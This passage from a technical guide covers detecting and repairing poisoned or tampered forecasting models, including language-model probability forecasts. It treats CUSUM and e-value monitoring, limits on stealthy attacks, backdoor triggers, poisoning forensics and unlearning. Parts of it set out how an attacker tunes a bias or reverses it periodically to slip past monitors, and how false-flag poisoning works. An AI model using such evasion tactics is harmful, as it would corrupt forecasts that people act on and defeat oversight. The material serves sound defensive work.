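A bias one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, so the accumulated error by then is about five times as large. The total added squared error is the same for both, apart from rounding, because each day adds bias² and the number of days to detection, n, is 7.85 × noise² / bias², rounded up to a whole day.

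The best size of bias for an attacker therefore depends on the kind of damage they want. If the victim's costs rise with the square of the error, a smaller bias does the same total damage over more days. If the costs are proportional to the error, as they are when the attacker is a trader selling to the supplier, halving the bias doubles the total damage before detection but takes four times as long.

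An attacker with a deadline has less choice. Suppose the supplier runs the test once, at the end of the year. A bias of 4.4 MWh a day adds up to about 1,600 MWh, but the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. An attacker who accepts at most a 20% chance of detection has to keep the bias below 1.8 MWh a day, or about 640 MWh in total.

### The cumulative sum chart

A test at the end of the year is no help in February. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, checks for a bias every day by keeping two running totals of the errors, one for each direction. The formulas below follow *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except that they use MWh in place of standard deviations:

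upward sum = max(0, yesterday's upward sum + error − k)

downward sum = max(0, yesterday's downward sum − error − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes both sums drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong, and the floor at zero keeps a long good period from hiding a later bias. For example, with k = 7.5 MWh:

| Day | Forecast error | Upward sum | Downward sum |
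|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22 | 14.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 3 | +41 | 33.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +5 | 31 | 0 |
| 5 | +38 | 61.5 | 0 |

The first setting, k, should be half the bias the supplier wants to find, because this gives the shortest average detection delay of any chart with the same false alarm rate, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. Raising the second setting, the alarm limit h, reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

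Suppose the supplier accepts one false alarm about every 370 days on average. The earlier 90 MWh limit on single errors has this rate, because a normally distributed error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 times, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* shows. About one in ten charts with this average gives a false alarm within the first 39 days.

Siegmund's approximation gives the average wait for one of the two sums, with everything measured in units of the noise:

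average wait = (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here d is the bias minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For a sound forecast, the bias is zero and d = −k. Since there are two sums, each should give a false alarm only once in 740 days on average. For a bias of 15 MWh, k is 0.25 times the noise, and solving the formula for an average wait of 740 days gives h = 8.0, or 240 MWh. With the bias present, d becomes 0.25 and the average wait falls to 29 days. For a bias of 3 MWh, k is 0.05, h is 17.7 (530 MWh), and the average wait with the bias present is 207 days.

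*A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) compared the approximation with simulations. For a chart with one false alarm in 200 observations, the approximation gave average waits of 21.72 and 7.34 observations for two sizes of bias, and the simulations gave 21.67 and 7.31.

The next table shows how many days the chart takes, on average, to raise an alarm in the right direction if the supplier tunes it to the wrong bias. In every case, the chart raises one false alarm in 370 days.

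| Check | Bias of 15 MWh | Bias of 3 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Single errors above 90 MWh | 161 | 536 |
| CUSUM tuned to 15 MWh | 29 | 265 |
| CUSUM tuned to 3 MWh | 39 | 207 |

Either chart, even if tuned to the wrong size of bias, is much better than the check on single errors. However, the wait of 207 days is not much shorter than the wait for a false alarm. Counting alarms in both directions, the chart tuned to 3 MWh gives an alarm after about 200 days with the bias and 370 days without it, so one alarm is weak evidence of a bias. If the supplier wants only one false alarm in ten years, the average wait rises to 47 days for the large bias and 549 days for the small one.

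These waits also affect an attacker's choice of bias. In the chart with one false alarm in 370 days, the 15 MWh bias has added squared error equal to 7.2 times the squared noise by the average alarm, compared with 2.1 times for the 3 MWh bias. The equality in the previous section applies only to the test with a fixed number of days. The smaller bias still adds more total error, 622 MWh compared with 432 MWh.

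### Correlated errors, changing conditions and many charts

All these figures assume independent errors of constant size. In the earlier case where half of each day's error carries over to the next, the fixed test needs three times as many days, about 95 for the large bias and 2,355 for the small one. A CUSUM that ignores this correlation gives false alarms too often. By a rough calculation, the chart tuned to 15 MWh would give one every month or two.

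The supplier can remove the correlation by charting today's error minus half of yesterday's. This also halves a constant bias, from 15 to 7.5 MWh, but lowers the noise only from 30 to 26 MWh. With new settings, the chart takes about 62 days to detect the large bias and 320 days to detect the small one.

Errors in forecasts made several days ahead are correlated even if the model is perfect. Seven-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share six days, and an unexpected event on any of those days can make both forecasts wrong. To avoid this overlap, the supplier can run seven charts, each using every seventh forecast, but each chart will take longer to detect a bias.

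The noise also changes with the seasons. Suppose it is 40 MWh in winter and 20 MWh in summer. A fixed limit of 90 MWh would then give a false alarm about every 41 days in winter and practically none in summer. Dividing each error by the usual noise for the season solves this. The forecast is still most exposed in winter, when the scaled test needs 56 days to find a bias of 15 MWh, compared with 14 days in summer.

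Every chart needs a baseline period of normal operation, and this is a weak point when the bias is small. The average error over 100 days is uncertain by 3 MWh, as much as the bias the chart is supposed to find. Two years of errors reduce the uncertainty to 1.1 MWh, but if the tampering began before those two years, its effect is included in the baseline. Retraining also changes the baseline, so if an attacker starts on the day a new model goes into service, the bias may look like a feature of that model.

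Large organisations monitor many forecasts, which makes false alarms more likely. If the supplier tests 24 hourly forecasts separately at the 5% level and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. Dividing the 5% by 24 restores the overall rate but almost doubles the number of days needed to detect a bias, to 62 for a bias of half the noise and 1,537 for a tenth of the noise. A set of 24 CUSUM charts that together give one false alarm in 370 days detects the same biases after an average of 54 and 712 days. An extra chart of the daily total helps if the attacker has shifted all the hourly forecasts in the same direction, because the biases add up faster than the noise.

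### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The fixed test is valid for only one look at the data, on a date chosen in advance. Someone who repeats it after each of the first 100 forecasts and stops at the first alarm has a 37% chance of flagging a sound model as biased. In practice, people check whenever they become worried. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) proposes a method that allows checking at any time.

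Forecasts can be monitored for a small persistent bias using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. It works like the payoff of a fair bet against the model. The tester starts with €1 and stakes all the money held so far on each new forecast error. If the model is sound, the tester can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues and however often anyone checks. Raising an alarm at €20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole monitoring period.

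For a suspected upward bias of half the noise, one suitable bet multiplies the capital by

e^(0.5 × error / noise − 0.125)

An error of +30 MWh raises the capital by 46%, and an error of −30 MWh cuts it by 46%. If the bias is real, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.125 a day. A tester who puts half the money on each direction then needs about 30 days on average to reach €20. With a bias of a tenth of the noise and a bet designed for it, the tester would also reach €20, but in about 740 days. These averages are close to the fixed test's 32 and 785 days, and the tester doesn't have to choose a date in advance.

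The bet above is slow to detect a bias that starts late. It typically loses almost all its capital during a year of sound forecasts, and recovering the loss would take roughly another year of biased ones. The CUSUM avoids this loss. The logarithm of each day's factor in the bet is 0.5 × (error / noise − 0.25). When k is half the bias, the CUSUM adds the same quantity to its upward sum, apart from a constant factor. Its floor at zero is therefore equivalent to topping the capital back up to €1 whenever it falls below that. However, the CUSUM lacks the bet's lifetime guarantee and produces false alarms at a steady rate.

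Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, test forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible inflation rates. For each forecast, they record how much probability it placed below the actual outcome. For a sound forecaster, these numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, inflation keeps coming in higher than predicted, and if they cluster at both ends, the forecaster is overconfident. They place each new bet on the pattern that best fits the earlier numbers.

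In one study, nine forecasting models were tested on monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, up to 12 months ahead. The simplest models mostly did well. One family of more elaborate models was overconfident, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. The faults were concentrated in such episodes, and tests of the full period often missed them, because a period of forecasts that are too low can offset a later period of forecasts that are too high.

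An attacker could exploit this cancellation by reversing the bias every few months. A rising e-value would reveal the bias during the first period. A falling e-value is harder to interpret, because either the forecasts have become sound or the fault has changed form, as *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) points out.

Longer horizons weaken the test. For forecasts 12 months ahead, Grob and colleagues split the series into 12 parts without overlaps, bet on each separately and averaged the results. A formal alarm then requires about 6.8 times as much capital. The forecasts in the study went wrong for economic reasons, so it doesn't show how well the method works against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

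### Probability forecasts

A language model that gives the factory a 30% chance of closing is neither right nor wrong when the factory closes, so testers judge it over many questions with the Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. If events with a true probability q all receive the forecast p, the expected score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability. For events with a true probability of 30%, the first term is 0.21. An attacker who raises every forecast by 3 percentage points adds 0.0009, and raising them by 10 points adds 0.01. Scores on single questions vary by more than 0.15, so detecting the 3-point bias in the average score would take over 200,000 questions.

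A direct check of calibration is far more efficient. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events it rates at 30% happen, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on. Calibration says nothing about skill, since someone who always answers with the long-run average is calibrated too, but it is the property that a constant tilt destroys. Each outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 percentage points. The formula for the electricity forecasts then gives

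n = 7.85 × 0.21 / tilt²

Detecting a 3-point bias takes about 1,830 resolved questions, and detecting a 10-point bias takes about 165. At five questions a week, that is seven years for the smaller bias and about eight months for the larger one. The questions must also be independent. Fifty questions that all depend on the same election provide little more information than one question.

An attacker who wants to favour one company would tilt only the forecasts about that company. The tester then needs the same number of questions on that company alone, because questions on other topics dilute the effect. If the attacker raises the probabilities of good news and lowers those of bad news, the average tilt can be zero even within the topic. The tester therefore has to reverse the bad-news questions before averaging, so that every question asks about something favourable to the company.

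### Comparison with a reference forecast

Most of the noise in these tests comes from the outcomes. A second forecast of the same quantity avoids it, because the two forecasts can be compared before anything has happened. Suppose the answers of a suspect language model and a reference forecaster usually differ by a random 8 percentage points, with no difference on average. Then 8 takes the place of 46 in the formula, and a tilt of 3 points shows up after

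7.85 × (8 / 3)² = 56 questions

The tester can write 56 questions about the company in the morning and have the result in the afternoon, because none of the questions has to resolve first.

The gain for the electricity forecast is similar. If a sound reference forecast usually differs from the main model by 10 MWh, detecting a 3 MWh bias takes 88 days instead of 785, and detecting a 15 MWh bias takes four. The supplier needs to know the usual average gap between the two forecasts from an earlier clean period. If that period is no longer than the test, detection takes twice as many days.

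When the two forecasts differ, the supplier still needs outcomes, an examination of the inputs or a third forecast to decide which is wrong. But a large unexplained gap is a good reason to postpone a purchase, whereas an error discovered a month later is found too late to do so.

Agreement between two forecasts is reassuring only to the extent that their sources are separate. If both use false readings from the same meter, both are off by 15 MWh and the difference between them stays at zero. If the reference forecast shares 80% of the bias, only a fifth of the bias appears in the difference, and detecting it takes 25 times as many days, about 2,180 instead of 88. The same applies to two language models with overlapping training data. Comparing their answers to more questions will not reveal the bias they share.

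### Limits on what a stealthy attacker can do

Each result so far depends on a particular test. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) studied how much damage an attacker can do while staying hard for any test to detect.

They studied a controller that steers a machine or process from a distance. It uses a Kalman filter, a rule that forecasts the next measurement and then corrects its picture of the process by part of the forecast error. The attacker replaces the controller's commands with others. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no test does better than a random guess. For less perfect attacks, Bai and colleagues measure stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance between what the controller sees during an attack and what it normally sees. If the distance per period is ε, the false alarm probability of any test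 that reliably finds the attack can shrink in the long run no faster than

e^(−ε × number of periods)

For a constant bias in independent, bell-shaped errors, the distance is

ε = ½ × (bias / noise)²

This is the one-dimensional case of a formula in Dong and Teixeira (2026), *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*. A bias half the size of the noise gives ε = 0.125, the daily growth of the tester's capital in the betting example. In the long run, each tenfold reduction in the false alarm probability takes at least about 18 more days for this bias, and 460 for a bias a tenth the size of the noise.

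Bai and colleagues proved an upper limit on the damage. For a process with one measured quantity, an attack at distance ε can raise the average squared error by at most (v − 1) × noise², where v is the solution above 1 of

v = 1 + 2ε + ln v

Noise here means the normal error in forecasting the next measurement. At ε = 0, v is 1, so a perfectly stealthy attack does no damage. For large ε, the limit grows roughly in proportion to ε. The worst attack adds independent random errors instead of a constant bias. The table applies the formula to a daily forecast with noise of 30 MWh.

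| Distance per day | Constant bias | Squared error it adds | Random errors at the same distance | Squared error they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 MWh | 9 | 11.5 MWh | 133 |
| 0.125 | 15 MWh | 225 | 28.2 MWh | 795 |

At the smaller distance, random tampering adds about 15 times as much squared error as a constant bias that is equally hard to detect. The supplier should therefore chart the size of the errors as well as their average. But a trader would still choose the bias, because random errors largely cancel over time. After a year, the 11.5 MWh errors typically add up to a net error of about 220 MWh in either direction, compared with 1,095 MWh for the constant bias.

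The proof assumes a linear process with fixed dynamics, Gaussian noise, and an attacker who knows the system but cannot foresee the noise. The attacker can reach the limit if the commands give enough control over the measurements. In one example where they did not, Bai and colleagues' attack still came fairly close. Knowing the exact state of the process gives the attacker no further advantage. Later work such as *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) analyzes the same trade-off using the same statistical distance.

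The most important assumption for forecasting is that nobody has tampered with the measurements. If the meter readings are false, the limit offers little protection, because the town's demand rule adapts to them within a week. If the attacker adds 15 MWh to every reading, the visible gap is 15 MWh on the first day, 6 MWh on each of the next six days, and zero after that. The statistical distance over the week adds up to 0.245, as much as two days of a 15 MWh bias in the output, and later readings add no further evidence.

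Dong and Teixeira study false sensors of this kind. They look for the constant bias that does a given amount of damage while being hardest to detect, then adjust the estimator to make that bias as easy to detect as possible. The ordinary Kalman filter is the best choice for detecting the first false reading, whichever sensors the attacker controls. Later, the estimator starts to follow the false readings, and other settings can do better. The method needs an exact linear model of the process, which the operator of a heating system may have but a weather service does not.

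The limit does not contradict the attacks on AI weather models, in which a chi-square test detected few of the altered inputs, because those models are nonlinear and the test was applied only to the inputs. A false forecast of extreme heat would still produce a very large forecast error two days later, when the actual weather is observed.

### Monitoring tried on attacked forecasts

In *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (2023), Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues tested how clearly an attack shows in the error statistics. They trained recurrent networks on household electricity use and Google's share price. With full access to the networks, they altered the inputs by up to 0.1 on the scale of the normalised data. That limit is larger than the two networks' typical errors, 0.085 and 0.040, so the attack was not especially subtle.

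They compared the errors before and after each attack using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows the results for one of their three attack methods.

| Aim of the attack | Household electricity | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Any large error | 1.00 | 0.96 |
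| Higher forecasts throughout | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Higher forecasts in one stretch | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Capped peaks in one stretch | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Govindarajulu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect, but a distance of 0.7 is easy to detect. The household figures are all multiples of 1/250, which suggests that each sample contains 250 errors. Two clean, independent samples of that size differ by more than 0.12 in about one comparison in 20. An alarm set at 0.12 would detect the attack that raised the household forecasts in one stretch, but not the one that capped the peaks.

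The comparison also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and it mixes the attacked stretch with all the others. A CUSUM of the signed errors at peak hours would probably detect the capped peaks sooner. On longer stretches of data, the altered inputs also contained unusually rapid fluctuations, which Govindarajulu and colleagues expect a simple frequency check to detect.

A backdoor is harder to detect because it leaves the errors unchanged on almost every day. Suppose a trigger appears on two days a year and lowers the forecast by 100 MWh each time. The average bias is then 0.55 MWh a day, which the fixed test would take about 64 years to detect. The CUSUM tuned to 15 MWh would usually miss it too, since one such day adds about 92 MWh to a sum that must reach 240 MWh to raise an alarm. The 90 MWh limit on single errors works better here, with a 63% chance of an alarm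 on each of the two days, so it is worth keeping alongside the CUSUM.

But that alarm comes after the supplier has bought too little power. Before the first trigger, the backdoor leaves no trace in the errors, so only a search for triggers in the model can help. On the day of a trigger, a reference forecast without the backdoor would differ from the main one by about 100 MWh instead of the usual 10, and the supplier would see the gap before placing the order.

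## Finding the cause and repairing the model

A false meter reading, a poisoned archive and a closed factory can all produce the same forecast error, so an alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. The supplier has to find the cause before repairing anything, because each cause needs a different repair and a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

### Preserving the evidence

The supplier should stop automatic retraining at once, since it would replace the suspect weights and might take in more false records. It should then copy the archive, all stored model versions, the program code, the inputs and random numbers used for each past forecast, the published forecasts, the outcomes and the access logs to a disk that nobody can overwrite. Meanwhile, it can use the reference forecast to buy power.

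An analyst can rebuild the archive as it stood on a given training date only if the supplier was already keeping old versions before the alarm. The data security sheet by CISA and its partners, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where each correction is added as a new entry and the old value stays.

### Rerunning old forecasts

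The supplier next reruns some of the doubtful forecasts on a separate computer, using the stored weights and inputs. If the rerun gives 1,024 MWh and the published figure was 1,009 MWh, something changed the calculation or its result. If the rerun also gives 1,009 MWh, the supplier tests the inputs and the model separately. It replaces the inputs with readings from a second meter, and then replaces the model with one trained on trusted data, to see which change alters the forecast.

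| Causes to tell apart | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Calculation fault or altered inputs | A rerun from the stored inputs removes the error if the calculation was at fault, and repeats it if the inputs were false |
| Calculation fault or poisoned training data | A rerun with the stored weights removes the error if the calculation was at fault, and repeats it if the weights are bad |
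| Calculation fault or real change | A rerun removes the error if the calculation was at fault, and repeats it if demand really changed |
| Altered inputs or poisoned training data | Independent readings correct the forecast if the inputs were false, but not if the weights are bad |
| Altered inputs or real change | Independent instruments contradict the data feed if someone altered it, and confirm it if the change is real |
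| Poisoned training data or real change | A model trained on trusted older data forecasts the current days well if poisoning caused the error, and makes a similar error if demand changed |

The supplier should also check the recorded outcomes against the second meter, since false records make a sound forecast look wrong. It should compare the hash of the stored weights with the one from the day of training, because someone may have edited the weights later.

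Two causes can also act together. With a backdoor, replacing either the poisoned weights or the input that contains the trigger removes the error. An adversarial input fitted to one model's weights can give the same result, so the table does not separate these two cases.

### Tampering or real change

According to the same data security sheet, gradual changes suggest ordinary drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This is a reasonable guess for crude attacks, but a factory closure also causes an abrupt change, and an attacker who raises a bias by 1 MWh each month produces a change that looks like drift.

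Whether the errors depend on the model is often a better clue. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers target the model in use, whereas most drift detectors assume that changes in the data are unrelated to it. When a factory closes, demand falls whichever model the supplier uses, so differently built models will all forecast too high. Inputs designed to mislead one neural network should affect other models much less. This clue doesn't help if an attacker adds 15 MWh to every meter reading, because that affects all models alike.

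A real change can also hide an attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker can add false records during a real change and so slow the model's adaptation to it. Suppose the town's factory, which used 100 MWh a day, closes, but recorded demand falls by only 80 MWh. An investigator who confirms the closure and looks no further will miss the 20 MWh discrepancy.

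### Tracing the harmful records

If the weights are bad, the supplier can use stored model versions to narrow the search before retraining anything. It runs old versions for the same affected day to find the earliest one that makes the error. With 24 monthly versions, this takes at most five runs if the supplier starts in the middle and halves the range each time. The harmful records probably entered the archive shortly before that version's training, unless they built up slowly over many months.

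The next step is to retrain the model without one source or one period at a time. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning* (2022) treats a group of records as potentially malicious if the model becomes more accurate without it, and notes that this takes many retrainings. Testing six sources and 24 months takes 30 retrainings. If each takes 36 minutes, the ordinary training time in the traffic experiments with TimeGuard, the total is 18 hours.

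When a single group caused the error, repeatedly halving the suspect set finds it faster than removing one group at a time. With 64 suspect groups, the analyst first retrains the model without 32 of them. If the error disappears, the group that caused it is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. The analyst then splits that half in the same way, and identifies the group after six retrainings.

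However, halving fails if the attacker has spread the false records evenly. In the screening example with the 100 inconspicuous records, removing a random half of the archive leaves about 50 false and 500 genuine records, so the slope stays at 1,750 / 950 = 1.84. The analyst therefore has to group the records by something that limited the attacker, such as meter, user account or month.

Backdoors cause a similar problem because a fraction of the poisoned records can sustain them. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a simple image backdoor still worked after a random half of its poisoned images was removed and the model was retrained. The analyst can instead start from trusted data, add one suspect group at a time, and check whether the backdoor appears.

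### Influence-based tracing

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. For the line in the screening example, the estimate is

change in slope without a record ≈ −x × (y − slope × x) / (sum of x²)

For one of the inconspicuous records, this gives a rise of 0.0008, the same as an actual refit gives. For a neural network, the analyst replaces the sum of squares with a table of second derivatives and also multiplies by the forecast's sensitivity to each weight.

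The estimates for all 100 false records add up to a predicted rise of 0.08 in the slope, but removing the records raises it by 0.16, because the formula keeps the denominator at 1,900 when the removal shrinks it to 1,000. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing records, especially in models with about as many weights as training records or more. Their rescaled version was more accurate on real datasets with little extra computation, and they describe a class of poisoning attacks that only the rescaled version would detect.

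One reading in a forecasting archive appears in several training examples, so the analyst also has to combine the reading's influence across all of them, as *TimeInf* (2024) does.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed what they describe as the first method for tracing a single wrong answer back to the poisoned records that caused it. The method sorts the records into two clusters by their effect on the weights, then makes the model approximately forget one cluster. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer, the method treats that cluster as clean and excludes it. It repeats this with the remaining records until it can't exclude any more. For a simple backdoor, the model's typical confidence in the wrong answer was about 91% at the start, 98% after it forgot a clean cluster, and 0.1% after it forgot a poisoned one.

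Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned records. A trace took between 2 and 209 minutes on one graphics processor. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in the test on small images. On a much larger image collection, they had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

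The method can also separate a backdoor from an adversarial input. Unlearning either cluster disturbs the effect of an adversarial input, so if neither cluster can be ruled out, the training data are probably not the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on four kinds of adversarial input and on ordinary errors, and the method never attributed any of them to poisoning.

The newer method by Li and colleagues also starts from one affected result. It blurs, rotates or recolours the test image, pairs it with a random label, and recalculates the influence of every training record. The influence of poisoned records drops almost every time, while that of clean records shows no steady pattern. Li and colleagues report that their method led to better repairs than five other detection methods in tests with three attacks that poisoned at most 1% of the images.

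Both methods trace wrong labels in classifiers, and nobody appears to have tested either on forecasts. With a small constant bias, there is also no single wrong answer to start from. An analyst could start from the average gap between the suspect forecasts and a clean reference forecast, but would have to test this on records that a colleague planted.

Even an accurate trace identifies only records, and an attacker may have arranged for them to implicate someone else. Shan and colleagues call this a false flag attack and want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on tracing rarely considers participants who manipulate their own scores. The supplier should therefore check that the provenance records and access logs agree with the trace before accusing a data provider.

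### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Computing cost | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Almost none | A version older than the false records | Ignores recent real changes |
| Retrain on verified data | Full training | A nearly complete list of harmful records | Records left in the archive can restore the effect |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Up to a tenth of full training in the tests below | Trusted data | Targeted changes and backdoors often survive |
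| Unlearn the harmful records | Up to a tenth of full training in the tests below | Usually a complete list of harmful records | Traces remain, and accuracy can collapse |

The supplier can produce tomorrow's forecast with the last version of the model that does not make the error. Returning to that version does not change the archive, so the next retraining would bring the error back unless someone has removed the harmful records. The supplier must also replace any of the bad model's forecasts that it used to fill gaps in the archive.

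Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. For a fitted line, the analyst can do this easily and exactly by subtracting the false records' contributions from both sums. The clean slope is then (3,500 − 1,500) / (1,900 − 900) = 2.00. Neural networks have no equally simple method, so researchers have developed approximate ones.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Each method was given the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation, but none matched retraining across all the attacks.

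Continuing to train on clean data worked fairly well against an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. Continued training typically failed against attacks on chosen inputs. Retraining only the last layers of the network lowered accuracy to 43.3%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler linear models. Poisoned records move the weights further than the same number of ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect. A demand model with one extra weight shows why:

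forecast = slope × x + w × trigger

The trigger is zero on every clean day, so w does not affect the error and clean training never changes w. In a real network, clean and triggered inputs share weights, so clean training can weaken a backdoor by accident, as it did in some of the earlier experiments on forecasting and language models.

Later work has answered only part of this criticism. Li and colleagues found that some unlearning methods remove poisoning if the list of harmful records is reasonably accurate, but lose much accuracy if the list includes many clean ones. Retraining and continued training on the remaining records were least affected by such mistakes. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data, and found that the success of unlearning varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

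Retraining can fail when the list of harmful records is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining failed even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated records. A method that weakens the weights most important to the known poisoned records removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of those records were known. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved this method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. If tracing has found only a few of the harmful records, such a method is worth trying alongside retraining.

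There is little evidence on unlearning in forecasting models. The review *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a 2024 method for load forecasts that balances complete removal against accuracy. This balance may suit a customer's privacy request, but incomplete removal would leave part of a planted bias in the model. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can also plant records that make some unlearning methods slower, which would delay the repair.

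It is also unsafe to rely on the usual test of unlearning, which checks whether the model still fits the removed records suspiciously well. In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, most methods did well on that test even though traces of the removed records remained. They found the traces by adding known random noise to some training records and checking whether the repaired model still responded to that noise. The supplier can also rerun the affected forecasts with the repaired model and compare them with those of a model trained only on trusted data.

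### Estimating past damage

To correct past forecasts, the supplier recomputes each one that was affected. If the outputs were corrupted, it reruns the model with the stored weights and inputs, and the difference from the published forecast is the exact error the corruption introduced. If the inputs were altered, it replaces them with independent readings. If the training data was poisoned, it repeats each past retraining without the harmful records. It uses only data that existed at the time, because a model trained on the outcomes would make the old forecasts look worse than they were.

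Suppose 200 daily forecasts were each 2 units too high, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 20 units. If the supplier has only the outcomes, it adds up the 200 errors:

expected total = 200 × 2 = 400 units

standard error = √200 × 20 = 283 units

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The table assumes that each method happens to give the correct total of 400.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
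|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, with the sound model's average error known | 283 | −154 to 954 |
| Outcomes, with that average estimated from 200 earlier days | 400 | −384 to 1,184 |
| Clean rerun, uncertain by 1 unit a day at random | 14 | 372 to 428 |
| The same rerun, with a further 0.5 units of uncertainty shared by all days | 101 | 202 to 598 |

The supplier can't rule out from outcomes alone that the total was zero. The rerun is far more precise because the noise in the outcomes cancels out, as it does with a reference forecast. The last row shows that even a small lasting error in the clean model matters, since it adds up over 200 days just as the planted bias does. Training the clean model several times on different parts of the trusted data gives a rough idea of this shared uncertainty.

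Estimates from outcomes also tend to be too high if they use the days that set off the alarm, because an alarm is more likely when chance has pushed the errors in the same direction as the bias. They leave the start date uncertain too, whereas a rerun after output corruption shows the first day the published number differs from the rerun's.

To convert the total into a financial loss, the supplier has to work out what it would have bought each day with the corrected forecast, and at what price.

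Some past values and forecasts cannot be recovered. If someone heated a sensor, nobody recorded the true temperature, and neighbouring stations give only an estimate. An old forecast may be impossible to rerun because the developer has withdrawn the language model or the search results it used have changed. If a hospital opened extra beds because of a false forecast, nobody can tell exactly from its records how many patients would have come otherwise. The supplier should mark such values as unknown in the archive, because a plausible guess would become training data for the next model.
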